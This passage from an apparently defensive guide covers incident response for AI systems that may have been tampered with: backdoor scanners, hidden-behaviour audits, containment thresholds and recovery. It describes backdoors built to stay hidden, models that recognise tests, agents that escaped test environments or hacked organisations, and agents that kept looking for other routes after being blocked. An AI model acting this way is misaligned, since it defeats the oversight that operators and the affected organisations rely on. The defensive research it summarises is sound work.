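If a team has an earlier version of the model that it trusts, it can give both versions the same inputs under the same settings and compare the results. If the suspect model's true failure rate were *p*, the probability of it completing 3,000 trials without a failure would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so a team that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 trials without a failure.

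A service that handles ten million requests a month could therefore fail up to 10,000 times a month without contradicting the result. The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test, so repeating one request 3,000 times would show almost nothing about how the model handles other requests. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in a million, 3,000 ordinary requests have a 0.3% chance of including it.

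Real models usually fail some of the time, which makes the comparison with the trusted version more important. If both versions fail about 2% of the time, chance alone can produce a gap of 0.7 percentage points between them in 3,000 trials each. A team that treats every small difference as a sign of tampering will often raise false alarms.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *ToxScreen* that a backdoor can barely change a model's ordinary test results. They built roughly 800 backdoored models and trained clean counterparts on the same data without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness, moved by up to 10%, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. But they could measure the shift only because they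 had a clean counterpart for each model, which a responder seldom has. A legitimate update might also move the score.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A capable model with a hidden objective might behave well in 3,000 trials because it recognises them as trials. Replaying real requests from the logs reduces this risk, but only if the replay closely resembles the original conditions.

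### Scanning for backdoors

Backdoor scanners try to find hidden behaviour without waiting for someone to use the trigger. Microsoft's scanner relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. It prompts the model to reproduce fragments of memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how strongly they capture the model's attention and how predictable they make its answers. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, which makes the search easier. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that a customer can reach only over the internet.

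According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21%, by the same calculation used for clean trials. The scanner did less well on backdoors that produced varied output, such as insecure code. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the paper concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large frontier model.

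*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't rely on memorised text. The researchers train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a broader set of prompts and look for the largest differences. The training prompts don't include the trigger, so the imitation has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour. One of their test models quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts on related subjects also stood out, which would give an investigator a clue.

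Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by these differences and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing prompts related to the backdoor near the top. For eight backdoored models, one version of the method scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. A person must then interpret the ranked prompts to judge whether the model has been altered. The method also depends on including some prompts close to the trigger. A model that had no information about the backdoors generated most of the test prompts, but the researchers specified a few of the groups close to the triggers themselves.

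Researchers who tried Microsoft's approach on one of their own backdoored models found only weak signs of memorised examples. It makes sense to use both methods, since they rely on different traces.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender less help. The defender had the weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data or trusted model for comparison. Three methods that search automatically for a harmful input never found the planted trigger. A simpler method tried about 24,000 short strings, each on around 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

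This result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the researchers always included the trigger in the list. A real defender would have to guess it, and 24,000 strings already make 576 million possible pairs. Ranking first also sometimes meant little. In one model, 97% of random strings produced the unwanted answer, so the trigger barely stood out. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring how each string affected the model's internal safeguards. They also consider a model suspicious if almost any string can mislead it, although poor safety training could have the same effect.

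Detectors can also perform worse in use than in development. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In one round with language models, four teams' detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did roughly as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors hardly affected detection. Twelve models are too few for a general rule, but a responder shouldn't assume that a published detection rate will apply to an unfamiliar backdoor.

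TrojAI's detectors raised false alarms partly because clean models also develop weaknesses. An image classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for a planted trigger. An attacker could exploit either the shortcut or a trigger, so the alarm matters for safety, but it is poor evidence that anyone tampered with the model. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean, which is one reason a team might rather restore an earlier version than repair a suspect one.

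### Watching a model while it runs

A team that can't find a trigger in advance can look for signs of one during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect when it was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% on a standard measure. The models were built for the experiments, and a backdoor designed to evade a known classifier might not leave the same signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that internal features identified prompts containing a trigger almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But these features did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off might not have stopped it.

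*LoRAScan* (2026) applies the idea to adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. On nearly 25,000 test prompts, half of which contained a trigger, its method rejected 98.5% of the triggered prompts and let through 96.6% of the clean ones. In ordinary use, where attacks are much rarer, the same error rate would block about 34,000 of every million harmless requests. A company might accept that for a few days while it investigates a suspect adapter, but probably not permanently.

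### A theoretical limit

No scanner is guaranteed to find every possible backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor in a classifier that is hidden from testers who can only send it inputs. Those testers could not feasibly find an input on which the classifier differs from the clean version. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure and that the testers have realistic computing power. Under further cryptographic assumptions, a backdoor in some simple types of network stays hidden even from someone who has the weights.

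The proof shows what a skilled trainer could do, but not that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a working language model. Cruder backdoors do leave traces, which the scanners have detected. Goldwasser and other colleagues later found that, for certain tasks, a defender can remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. Reese and colleagues still list cryptographically protected backdoors among the problems that need new defences.

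### Auditing for hidden behaviour

Someone might tamper with a model without adding a trigger, for example by training it to favour a particular government or to flatter its users in every conversation. Auditors look for such tendencies by questioning the model, giving it unusual tasks and inspecting its internal activity. In a 2025 "auditing game", Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged teams to discover it. One technique was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can bring out things it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

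*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using its best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

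Tools that used the model's internals never did as well as the best tools that worked through text alone, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but ignored it or drew the wrong conclusion. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the investigator, so a stronger one might do better.

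The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but most of the advantage disappeared when they had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing. An investigator doesn't know which training method a tamperer used, so a single success rate is a poor guide to what an audit would have caught.

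The study is also limited for incident responders because its success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a clean model. Every model had a hidden behaviour planted in it, and the agent knew to look for one. A suspicion from an audit should therefore lead to a specific test, such as checking whether the model treats two governments differently across a few thousand matched questions.

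### Disagreement over whether tampering is practical

Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues write that the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established". They report disagreement about how much tampering matters outside the laboratory. Some expect that people will be able to give more capable models objectives that are harder to detect, and worry that a small group could secretly influence widely used systems. Others believe that security measures will be enough to protect models.

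The experiment with 250 documents weakens the argument that large models are safe because an attacker would have to poison an unrealistic share of their data. It doesn't weaken the argument that attackers can't control whether their text gets through filtering, enters the training set or has the intended effect. *AI Integrity* describes poisoning of public data as "spray and pray" for this reason. But the same report cites a real case in which a person known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and gave DeepSeek's R1 model a basic backdoor. This case suggests that simple tampering from outside is possible, but it doesn't show that an attacker could do it reliably or with a more ambitious aim.

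People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Someone who posts text on the web has little control over how it affects a model, whereas someone with access to the later stages of training can choose the examples and check whether they worked. The security measures that the optimists rely on therefore have to work against insiders too.

Responders can choose a sensible check before they know whether the model has been altered. If access logs show that someone used the training systems without a good reason, the team should examine the training data and run a backdoor scan early. Without such evidence, it should start with the hash, the instructions and the retrieved documents, because these are quick to check and the results are easier to interpret.

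### What each check can settle

| Check | What it needs | What it can settle | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file and a trusted reference | Whether the file is the one that the developer recorded | Whether the model was sound when the developer recorded it |
| Signature | The file and the signer's public key | Whether someone with the signing key approved the file | Whether that person was honest or had stolen the key |
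| Hardware attestation | Suitable chips and an expected value | What the machine loaded, if the measurement includes the weights | What instructions or documents the agent received later |
| Comparison of instructions, memory and documents | A snapshot from before the incident | Which text has changed | Whether a legitimate-looking addition is harmful, or whether the weights are sound |
| Search of training data | The data, usually held by the developer | Whether known suspicious patterns are present | Whether a few hundred unfamiliar documents are harmful |
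| Behavioural comparison | A trusted version and many realistic inputs | An upper limit on failures for inputs like those tested | What happens when a rare trigger appears, or when the model recognises a test |
| Backdoor scan | The weights and, for some methods, a clean model | Which trigger or subject to investigate; a working trigger confirms the behaviour | Whether a model with no findings is clean, or who planted a trigger |
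| Audit for hidden behaviour | Extended access to the model and a skilled investigator | Which tendencies deserve a specific test | Whether a model that reveals nothing has nothing to hide |

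## Choosing when to wait, isolate, rebuild and restore

None of these checks can completely rule out that a model has been compromised, and several take days or weeks. In the meantime, the team has to decide what to do with the system, including whether to leave it running.

### The options, from watching to rebuilding

The company whose agent sends files to an unknown address could do any of the following, listed roughly from least to most disruptive.

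| Option | What it costs | How easily the team can undo it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Staff time, plus any harm that continues | Nothing to undo, but nobody can recall leaked files | Everything |
| Remove the agent's tools | The agent can answer questions but not act | In minutes | An intruder's access to other systems |
| Isolate the agent or its machine | The service stops | Usually within hours | Footholds elsewhere |
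| Revert to an earlier model | Recent improvements, and perhaps fixes for known flaws | Easily, if the team keeps both versions | Tampered instructions or memory, and any tampering older than the earlier version |
| Run the task by hand | Slower work and more staff | Easily | The agent itself, unless someone also disconnects it |
| Shut down the whole service | Everything that depends on it stops | A restart is possible, but the contents of working memory are gone | The cause |
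| Rebuild from known-good images | Days or weeks of work | Hardly at all, and any evidence nobody copied is lost | The original way in, if the images contain the same flaw |

The order varies between organisations. *SoK* describes operators of critical infrastructure that have to keep their systems running continuously, often on old equipment and with little time for testing. In one of its scenarios, an electricity company's AI assistant helps engineers diagnose faults and plan switching. The company could disconnect the assistant with little disruption if its engineers can still do the work themselves, but it could not shut down the grid's control systems while it investigated. *SoK* describes how to limit such an assistant in advance, with narrow permissions, the ability to restore earlier versions and human approval for important actions. An organisation that has done this can use the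 less disruptive options in the table when it needs them.

### Containment steps for different AI systems

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework matches short-term containment to the way a system is built.

| Kind of system | Containment steps |
|---|---|
| Basic language model | Check inputs more strictly, filter content, reduce the randomness of answers |
| Model with memory | Reset the memory, separate users' sessions, delete conversation history |
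| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data sources, check what the model retrieves |
| Agent | Disable tools, demand stronger authorisation, cut permissions to the minimum |
| Agent that also retrieves documents | Combine these steps, with attention to the connections between components |

Some of these steps are much stronger than others. An agent without tools can't send files anywhere, whatever is wrong with it. Making a model's answers less random doesn't remove a planted instruction, and might make the model follow it more consistently.

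Deleting memory and conversation history can also destroy evidence. The framework therefore calls for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the weights and the database that the model searches. Copying could take hours while files are still leaving the company. A team can avoid most of the conflict between preserving evidence and stopping the leak by disabling the agent's tools immediately, which leaves its memory and documents intact. It can then make the copies before deleting anything.

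The framework distinguishes four levels at which a team can remove the cause. The team might delete poisoned data and rebuild the search database, return to a secure version of the model, correct the standing instructions, or filter the outputs. It should then try to reproduce the attack to check whether the fix worked. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version predates the tampering.

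The framework advises teams to consider the business impact of containment but doesn't include a way to compare that impact with the harm containment would prevent.

### The action threshold

A simple comparison of expected costs can fill that gap. Let *p* be the probability of a compromise, *L* the loss from a compromise if nobody acts, *C* the cost of acting, and *a* the share of that loss that acting would prevent.

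- Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*.
- Acting has an expected cost of *C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L*, because the team pays for the action either way and still suffers the part of the loss that it can't avert.

Acting is cheaper when *paL* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*aL*)

A team should act when the probability of compromise exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avert. Suppose that isolating the agent costs $200,000 and would avert 80% of a $5 million loss, or $4 million. The threshold is $200,000 / $4 million, or 5%. At a probability of 10%, the expected cost is $500,000 if the team does nothing and $300,000 if it isolates the agent, so it should isolate the agent even though there is probably no compromise.

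In the earlier example, a single alert gave a 4.3% probability of compromise, just below this threshold. An experienced analyst's confirmation raised it to between 11% and 17%, which is enough to act on. A team that waited until compromise was more likely than not would be setting its threshold ten times too high.

The threshold depends heavily on whose losses the team counts. If the company bears only $1 million of the $5 million loss and its customers bear the rest, a manager who counts only the company's share will calculate a threshold of 25%. In July 2026, much of the harm from OpenAI's decision to keep its tests running fell on Hugging Face. A team can make a similar error by using the typical loss instead of the average. If nine compromises in ten cost $1 million and the tenth costs $41 million, the average is $5 million, but staff who have seen only ordinary cases will expect a loss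 of $1 million.

The meaning of *p* also depends on the action. Isolation stops the file transfers whatever their cause, so *p* is the probability that harmful transfers are taking place, which is higher than the probability of a compromise. Rotating credentials mostly helps against someone who has stolen them, so for that step *p* is the probability of a compromise.

### Several options, several thresholds

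The 5% threshold comes from comparing isolation with doing nothing. If a cheaper measure would prevent part of the loss, the organisation has to justify only the extra cost of isolation. The next table adds invented figures for two more options.

| Option | Cost | Loss averted if there is a compromise | Best choice when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | $0 | $0 | Below 0.8% |
| Remove the agent's tools | $20,000 | $2.5 million | 0.8% to 12% |
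| Isolate | $200,000 | $4 million | 12% to 40% |
| Isolate and rebuild | $500,000 | $4.75 million | Above 40% |

Isolating the agent costs $180,000 more than removing its tools and averts another $1.5 million in losses if there has been a compromise, so it becomes worthwhile when the probability of compromise reaches 12%. At 10%, removing the tools is better, with an expected cost of $270,000 compared with $300,000 for isolation. A cheap partial measure therefore lowers the probability at which a team should act at all, but raises the probability at which it should take drastic action.

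These figures are more precise than any team's estimates will be during an incident. They are mainly useful in preparation, when managers can estimate what an hour without each service would cost and agree on rough thresholds. If the estimate of a loss is wrong by a factor of two, the threshold will be too, but the choice often stays the same. At a probability of 30%, for example, the choice is the same whether the threshold is 2.5%, 5% or 10%.

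### What it is worth to wait for an answer

A team can also postpone the choice while it investigates. In the earlier case with only two options, isolation or nothing, and a 10% probability of compromise, the best choice without more information is to isolate, at an expected cost of $300,000. If the team could learn for certain whether there is a compromise, it would isolate only if there were one. It would then have a 10% chance of paying $200,000 for isolation and losing the $1 million that isolation can't prevent, so the expected cost would fall to $120,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $180,000, which is the $200,000 cost of isolation multiplied by the 90% chance that isolation is unnecessary.

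If each hour of delay adds $100,000 to the loss from a compromise, and the probability of compromise is 10%, waiting costs an average of $10,000 an hour. The team could wait up to 18 hours for a certain answer before the delay cost more than the answer was worth. If each hour adds $1 million, the limit is 1.8 hours.

Information is most valuable when the probability of compromise is near the threshold for isolating the agent. A definitive answer is worth $190,000 at a probability of 5% but only $20,000 at 90%, because at 90% the team should isolate the agent anyway and will very likely be right.

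Real investigations don't provide certainty, and an imperfect answer can be worth far less than a certain one. If the team uses a search that finds 60% of compromises and never raises a false alarm, it isolates the agent when the search finds something. When the search finds nothing, the probability of compromise drops from 10% to 4.3%, just below the threshold, and the team leaves the agent running. Overall, there is a 4% chance that the search misses a compromise and the company loses the full $5 million. The expected cost of searching first is $272,000, only $28,000 less than isolating at once. Losses during the wait would cancel that saving after 2.8 hours at the slower rate, or about 17 minutes at the faster one.

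Most of the checks that could reveal a tampered model take longer than that. Where harm grows quickly, it makes more sense to isolate first and investigate afterwards. A partial measure can also allow more time for checks. If removing the agent's tools cut the extra loss from $1 million an hour to $100,000, the longest worthwhile wait for a certain answer would rise from 1.8 hours to 18, or about 16 after accounting for the $20,000 cost of removing the tools.

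### Mapping an intrusion before alerting the intruder

Once a team is confident that someone has broken in, it has a different reason to wait. Incident responders often advise finding all of an intruder's accounts and footholds before removing any. An intruder who notices that one account has stopped working may hide, destroy evidence or switch to an access route that the team hasn't found.

Mapping an intruder's access before evicting them makes sense when they do damage slowly. Suppose that immediate eviction leaves a foothold 40% of the time, that two days of mapping would reduce this to 10%, and that the intruder's return would cost $3 million. Mapping would then save an expected $900,000 (30% of $3 million). If the intruder does $10,000 of damage an hour, 48 hours of mapping costs $480,000 and is worthwhile. At $100,000 an hour it costs $4.8 million, so the team should cut off the intruder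 at once and be prepared to do it again. The two approaches break even at $18,750 an hour.

AI agents can push an intrusion well past that point. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to attack around 30 organisations. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the AI made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several a second. A high rate of requests doesn't necessarily mean rapid damage, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained administrator-level access in under 13 hours, well before a two-day mapping exercise would have ended.

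In 2025, Anthropic began banning hackers' accounts before it knew the full extent of their attack. It investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. Each ban could have warned the hackers, but it also stopped part of the attack. Anthropic was unusually well placed to do this because the hackers depended on its service, so it could watch for new accounts. A company that has been broken into can't assume it will see what the intruder does next.

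It is also unclear how much alerting the intruder matters when it is an AI agent. A criminal who realises that someone is watching may lie low for months, whereas OpenAI's agents in July responded to closed routes mainly by trying others. Those incidents were closely related, though, and an agent working for a careful human attacker could behave differently. A reasonable compromise is to prepare the whole eviction quietly, set a deadline based on the hourly loss, and cut off all the intruder's known access at once when the deadline arrives. Measures that protect the most valuable data without touching the intruder's accounts can begin earlier.

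Some containment has to be automatic to be fast enough. After its Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape its test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Ending a test by mistake does very little harm, so the threshold for ending one can be very low. The same classifier attached to a hospital's scheduling system would need a much higher threshold, because stopping that system by mistake would do more harm.

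### Optimal stopping

The threshold formula treats the decision as a single choice between acting now and never acting. In practice, a team can check the evidence every few minutes and decide again, so choosing when to act is an optimal stopping problem. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies this approach to a company network with a public gateway.

In their model, time passes in steps, and if no intrusion has begun, there is a 1% chance that one begins at each step. The defender sees only the number of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts during each step, and uses these to update a belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way. The defender then chooses whether to continue or to "stop", which means taking the next defensive action on a fixed list.

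The belief changes in two stages. Suppose it starts at 5%. It first rises to 5.95%, because an intrusion could have begun since the last step. Bayes' rule then adjusts it for the new alerts. If the alerts are three times as probable during an intrusion as without one, the belief rises to 16%. If they are half as probable during an intrusion, it falls to 3.1%.

The defender earns points for every step of normal service and for each action that interferes with an intrusion, and loses points for every step that an intrusion continues. The experiments used three actions:

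1. revoke all user certificates, which recovers accounts that the attacker has taken over
2. block the internet addresses that the detection system has flagged
3. block all traffic through the gateway, which stops the intrusion but also the service

Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is a set of thresholds. The defender takes the next action once their belief in an intrusion passes a certain level, which stays the same or rises as fewer actions remain. Blocking the gateway therefore requires at least as much confidence as revoking certificates. This matches the pattern in the table of options. An additional reason for it is that a defender who has used the last action has nothing left to do, so it is better to be more certain before using it. For more than one action, the proof assumes, roughly, that higher alert counts always point more strongly towards an intrusion. A log full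 of false records might not meet this condition.

Being able to decide again later also affects the threshold. Waiting one more step can't be worse than never acting, because never acting remains possible. The best threshold is therefore at least as high as the one the simple formula gives, provided that the next step will bring useful evidence. If the logs record nothing useful or are unreliable, waiting gains little and the simple formula is a better guide.

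Exact solutions are impractical for a network of realistic size, so Hammar and Stadler had a learning algorithm find the thresholds by trial and error in a simulation. They took the simulation's statistics from measurements of a working copy of a 31-component network over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds each. Their algorithm outperformed the existing methods they compared it with.

The copy included three scripted attackers, who differed in skill and in how many defensive actions it took to stop them. The first action stopped the novice, who produced clearly more alerts than normal traffic. The experienced and expert attackers' alerts mostly overlapped with those from normal traffic. Good evidence was therefore scarcest for the expert, the one attacker who could be stopped only by blocking the gateway. A threshold policy can't fix that, since the defender's belief that an attack is under way will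 hardly change if the alerts look the same with or without one.

The numerical thresholds from such a simulation wouldn't transfer to a real company. An intrusion had a 1% chance of starting every 30 seconds, so one began after 50 minutes on average, far more often than in any ordinary organisation. The attackers also followed a fixed script and didn't react to the defender. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), an earlier version with only one defensive action, found that different kinds of attacker can lead to different thresholds, and responders seldom know at the start of an incident which kind they face. The order of the thresholds is the result most likely to carry over.

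### From stopping an intrusion to planning a recovery

Later research addresses the sequence of steps after an attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) treats recovery as a search for the quickest way to get from the current state to a fully restored one. A language model proposes actions, and a planner chooses among them by estimating how much longer recovery would take after each. Some actions save time by making intermediate steps unnecessary. The state is uncertain because it includes facts about the attacker that nobody can observe directly. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) likewise assigns each action a time in minutes and tries to minimise the total.

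Two systems from August 2026 test their plans in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before applying them to the real one. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), a planner decides which parts of the network to deal with first, and a small language model turns the plan into commands, which the system tests in the twin. The system had a recovery rate of about 90% across three attack scenarios, well above that of the leading general-purpose models it was compared with, and cut the time needed to carry out recovery actions by an average of 15.1%.

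Its main weakness is that the language model can misidentify the attacker's tactics, and the plan depends on that judgement. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) addresses this by replaying the suspected attack in the digital twin and using the result to correct the account of the attack. Responders can run a similar check without the software. If replaying the suspected events on a copy of the system doesn't produce the alerts the team saw, the team should doubt its explanation before acting on it.

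These recovery planners assume that an attack has happened. Minimising recovery time is a sensible goal in that case, but it doesn't account for the disruption caused by responding to an attack that never took place. A team that is still unsure whether it has been attacked needs to do the threshold calculation before it uses a recovery planner.

### FlipIt and periodic resets

All these methods rely on some sign of trouble. FlipIt, a game that Ronald Rivest and other cryptographers devised around 2012, models takeovers that leave no such sign. A defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password. Either can move at any time, and whoever moved last has control. A player can find out who has control only by moving. Each player's score is the time they spend in control, minus a penalty for each move they make.

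A defender who never sees the attacker can't wait for evidence, so the sensible strategy is to retake control regularly by rotating credentials and rebuilding machines, even when nothing seems wrong.

How often to do this depends on three quantities. Let *k* be the cost of a reset, *l* the loss for each day that an intruder has control, and *r* the daily probability of a takeover. With a reset every *T* days, the resets cost *k*/*T* a day. The probability of a takeover between two resets is about *rT*. When one happens, it comes halfway through the interval on average, so the intruder has control for *T*/2 days. The expected loss per interval is *rT* × *T*/2 × *l*, which is *lrT*/2 a day. The total daily cost is:

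*k*/*T* + *lrT*/2

Frequent resets make the first part large, and rare ones make the second part large. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*k*/(*lr*))

Suppose that a reset costs $5,000, an intruder in control costs $20,000 a day, and a takeover happens once every 200 days on average. Then *lr* is $100, 2*k*/(*lr*) is 100, and the best interval is the square root of that, 10 days. Resets cost $500 a day and takeovers another $500. Resetting every five days or every 20 would raise the total from $1,000 to just $1,250 a day, so a team with only a rough idea of the takeover rate can still choose a reasonable interval.

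Because the formula takes a square root, the interval between resets halves only when takeovers become four times as frequent. If agents that search for flaws around the clock raised the rate from one takeover every 200 days to one every two days, the company would need a reset about once a day, and it would do better to close the route the intruders are using. The formula also assumes that each takeover is independent of the last, but a flaw left open lets the same intruder return immediately after a reset. OpenAI's agents found another way out less than two days after the July rebuild.

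The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the schedule. An attacker who does can strike just after each reset and keep control for almost the whole interval. Varying the dates at random makes this harder. The defender can also reset so often that attacks stop being worthwhile. If a takeover costs the attacker $30,000 and earns $5,000 a day, resets less than six days apart leave no profit. This deterrent weakens as attacks become cheaper. If AI agents reduced the cost of a takeover to $500, the defender would have to reset more often than every 2.4 hours for the same effect.

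A full reset of an AI agent would include its credentials, machine, standing instructions and memory. Resetting the memory deletes what the agent has legitimately learned since the last snapshot, which makes *k* larger than for an ordinary server. If someone tampered with the model before the company stored its known-good image, every reset will reinstall the tampered model.

### What to rebuild, and in what order

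Organisations can also use the threshold formula to decide how much to rebuild after an incident. If rebuilding a machine costs $2,000 and missing a foothold on it would cost $1 million, the machine is worth rebuilding when the chance of a foothold is above 0.2%. Costs like these may explain why Hugging Face rebuilt every system it had doubts about, which came to about a third of its infrastructure.

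The order of rebuilding should follow what can change what. If an intruder controls the store from which machines install their software, any machine rebuilt before the store may pick up the intruder's changes. For the company with the file-sending agent, a sensible order would be:

1. the systems that issue credentials and administrator rights
2. the stores of software, images and model files
3. logging and monitoring, so that staff can trust what they see of the later steps
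4. the machines that run the model
5. the agent's instructions, documents and memory
6. the agent's tools and outside connections

The team has to rotate credentials at the start to cut off the intruder, but an intruder who still controls the system that issues them could obtain the new ones too. The team should therefore rotate them again after rebuilding that system.

Managers will often want a different order. Under the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, teams prioritise capabilities when they restore service, which in most companies means starting with whatever earns money or serves patients. If the agent's task is that urgent, a team can do it by hand or on a separate system with new credentials during the rebuild. Restoring the agent before the systems it depends on are rebuilt would save a few days, but the team might have to repeat the work.

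### Returning in stages

The same framework recommends restoring service gradually, with verification criteria, extra monitoring and approval from leadership at key points. It also calls for measures for telling normal behaviour from abnormal, but leaves each organisation to set the numbers.

The file-sending agent might first work on copies of old files, without any outside connection. It could then handle real files while a person approves each action, and later regain its tools one at a time, with outbound transfers last. Each stage needs a written condition for moving forward and another for moving back. Without a condition for moving back, a team under pressure may explain away a strange result because it has already promised a restoration date.

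In the summer of 2026, Anthropic set a condition of this kind for resuming outside testing. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, which it attributed to a misconfigured test environment run by another company. CNA reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of unreleased models for several weeks, briefly halted internal tests, and resumed the outside testing after putting new safeguards in place.

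### What quiet days are worth

After a rebuild, teams often monitor their systems for a period before declaring the incident over. Each day without trouble is evidence that no foothold remains, and teams can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an intruder still has a foothold, and that a foothold would show itself with a probability of 10% on any given day. The probability that it stays hidden for 14 days is 0.9¹⁴, or 22.9%. The probability that there is a foothold after 14 quiet days is therefore:

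(0.20 × 0.229) / (0.20 × 0.229 + 0.80) = 5.4%

It would take 31 quiet days to bring the figure below 1%.

Another day of watching is worthwhile if the chance of catching a foothold that day, multiplied by the loss this would avert, exceeds the cost of another day of restricted service. On the first day, with a 20% probability that a foothold exists and a 10% chance of catching it if it does, the chance of a catch is 2%. If an early catch would avert $4 million, that day is worth $80,000. After 14 quiet days, another day is worth only about $22,000. A company that loses $50,000 a day under the restrictions should lift them after six quiet days, when the probability of a foothold is still about 12%. If the restrictions cost it only $20,000 a day, it should keep them for a little over two weeks.

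Quiet days are weaker evidence of safety when an intruder is patient. If a foothold has only a 1% chance of being detected each day, 14 quiet days reduce the probability of compromise from 20% to 17.8%. If the intruder waits for the extra monitoring to end, the probability stays at 20%. The team usually doesn't know which kind of intruder it has. If half of the possible footholds belong to intruders who would stay completely silent, the probability after 14 quiet days is 13.3% instead of 5.4%, and further waiting will not bring it below about 11%.

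Quiet days are also weak evidence of safety if the system is idle. A backdoor that activates only when an agent handles a contract won't appear while the agent has no contracts to handle. The count of quiet days should therefore restart at each stage of the return, because restoring a tool gives an intruder or a tampered model a new opportunity. Rebuilding, rotating credentials and unannounced resets are more useful against an intruder who can outwait any quiet period, because they can remove a foothold that nobody has detected.

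### Waiting for vendors at Anthropic

Sometimes another organisation has to make the repair. In early October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems while taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through business software made by other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

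Anthropic said that the access covered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but not source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic shut off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic also switched off the affected services and restored them only after the vendors confirmed that they had closed the gaps.

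This was a sensible condition because Anthropic couldn't repair the software itself, and restoring the services earlier would have reopened a route that at least one outsider knew. The delay was also relatively easy to tolerate, because a company can manage for a while without some of its sales and personnel software. A business whose main product depended on the same vendor might have had to restore service with a partial fix and closer monitoring.

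A vendor can confirm that a known flaw is closed, but this doesn't show whether anyone used the flaw earlier and left a foothold. Anthropic reported no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws, but the value of that finding depends on how much its own logs and the vendors' logs would have shown.

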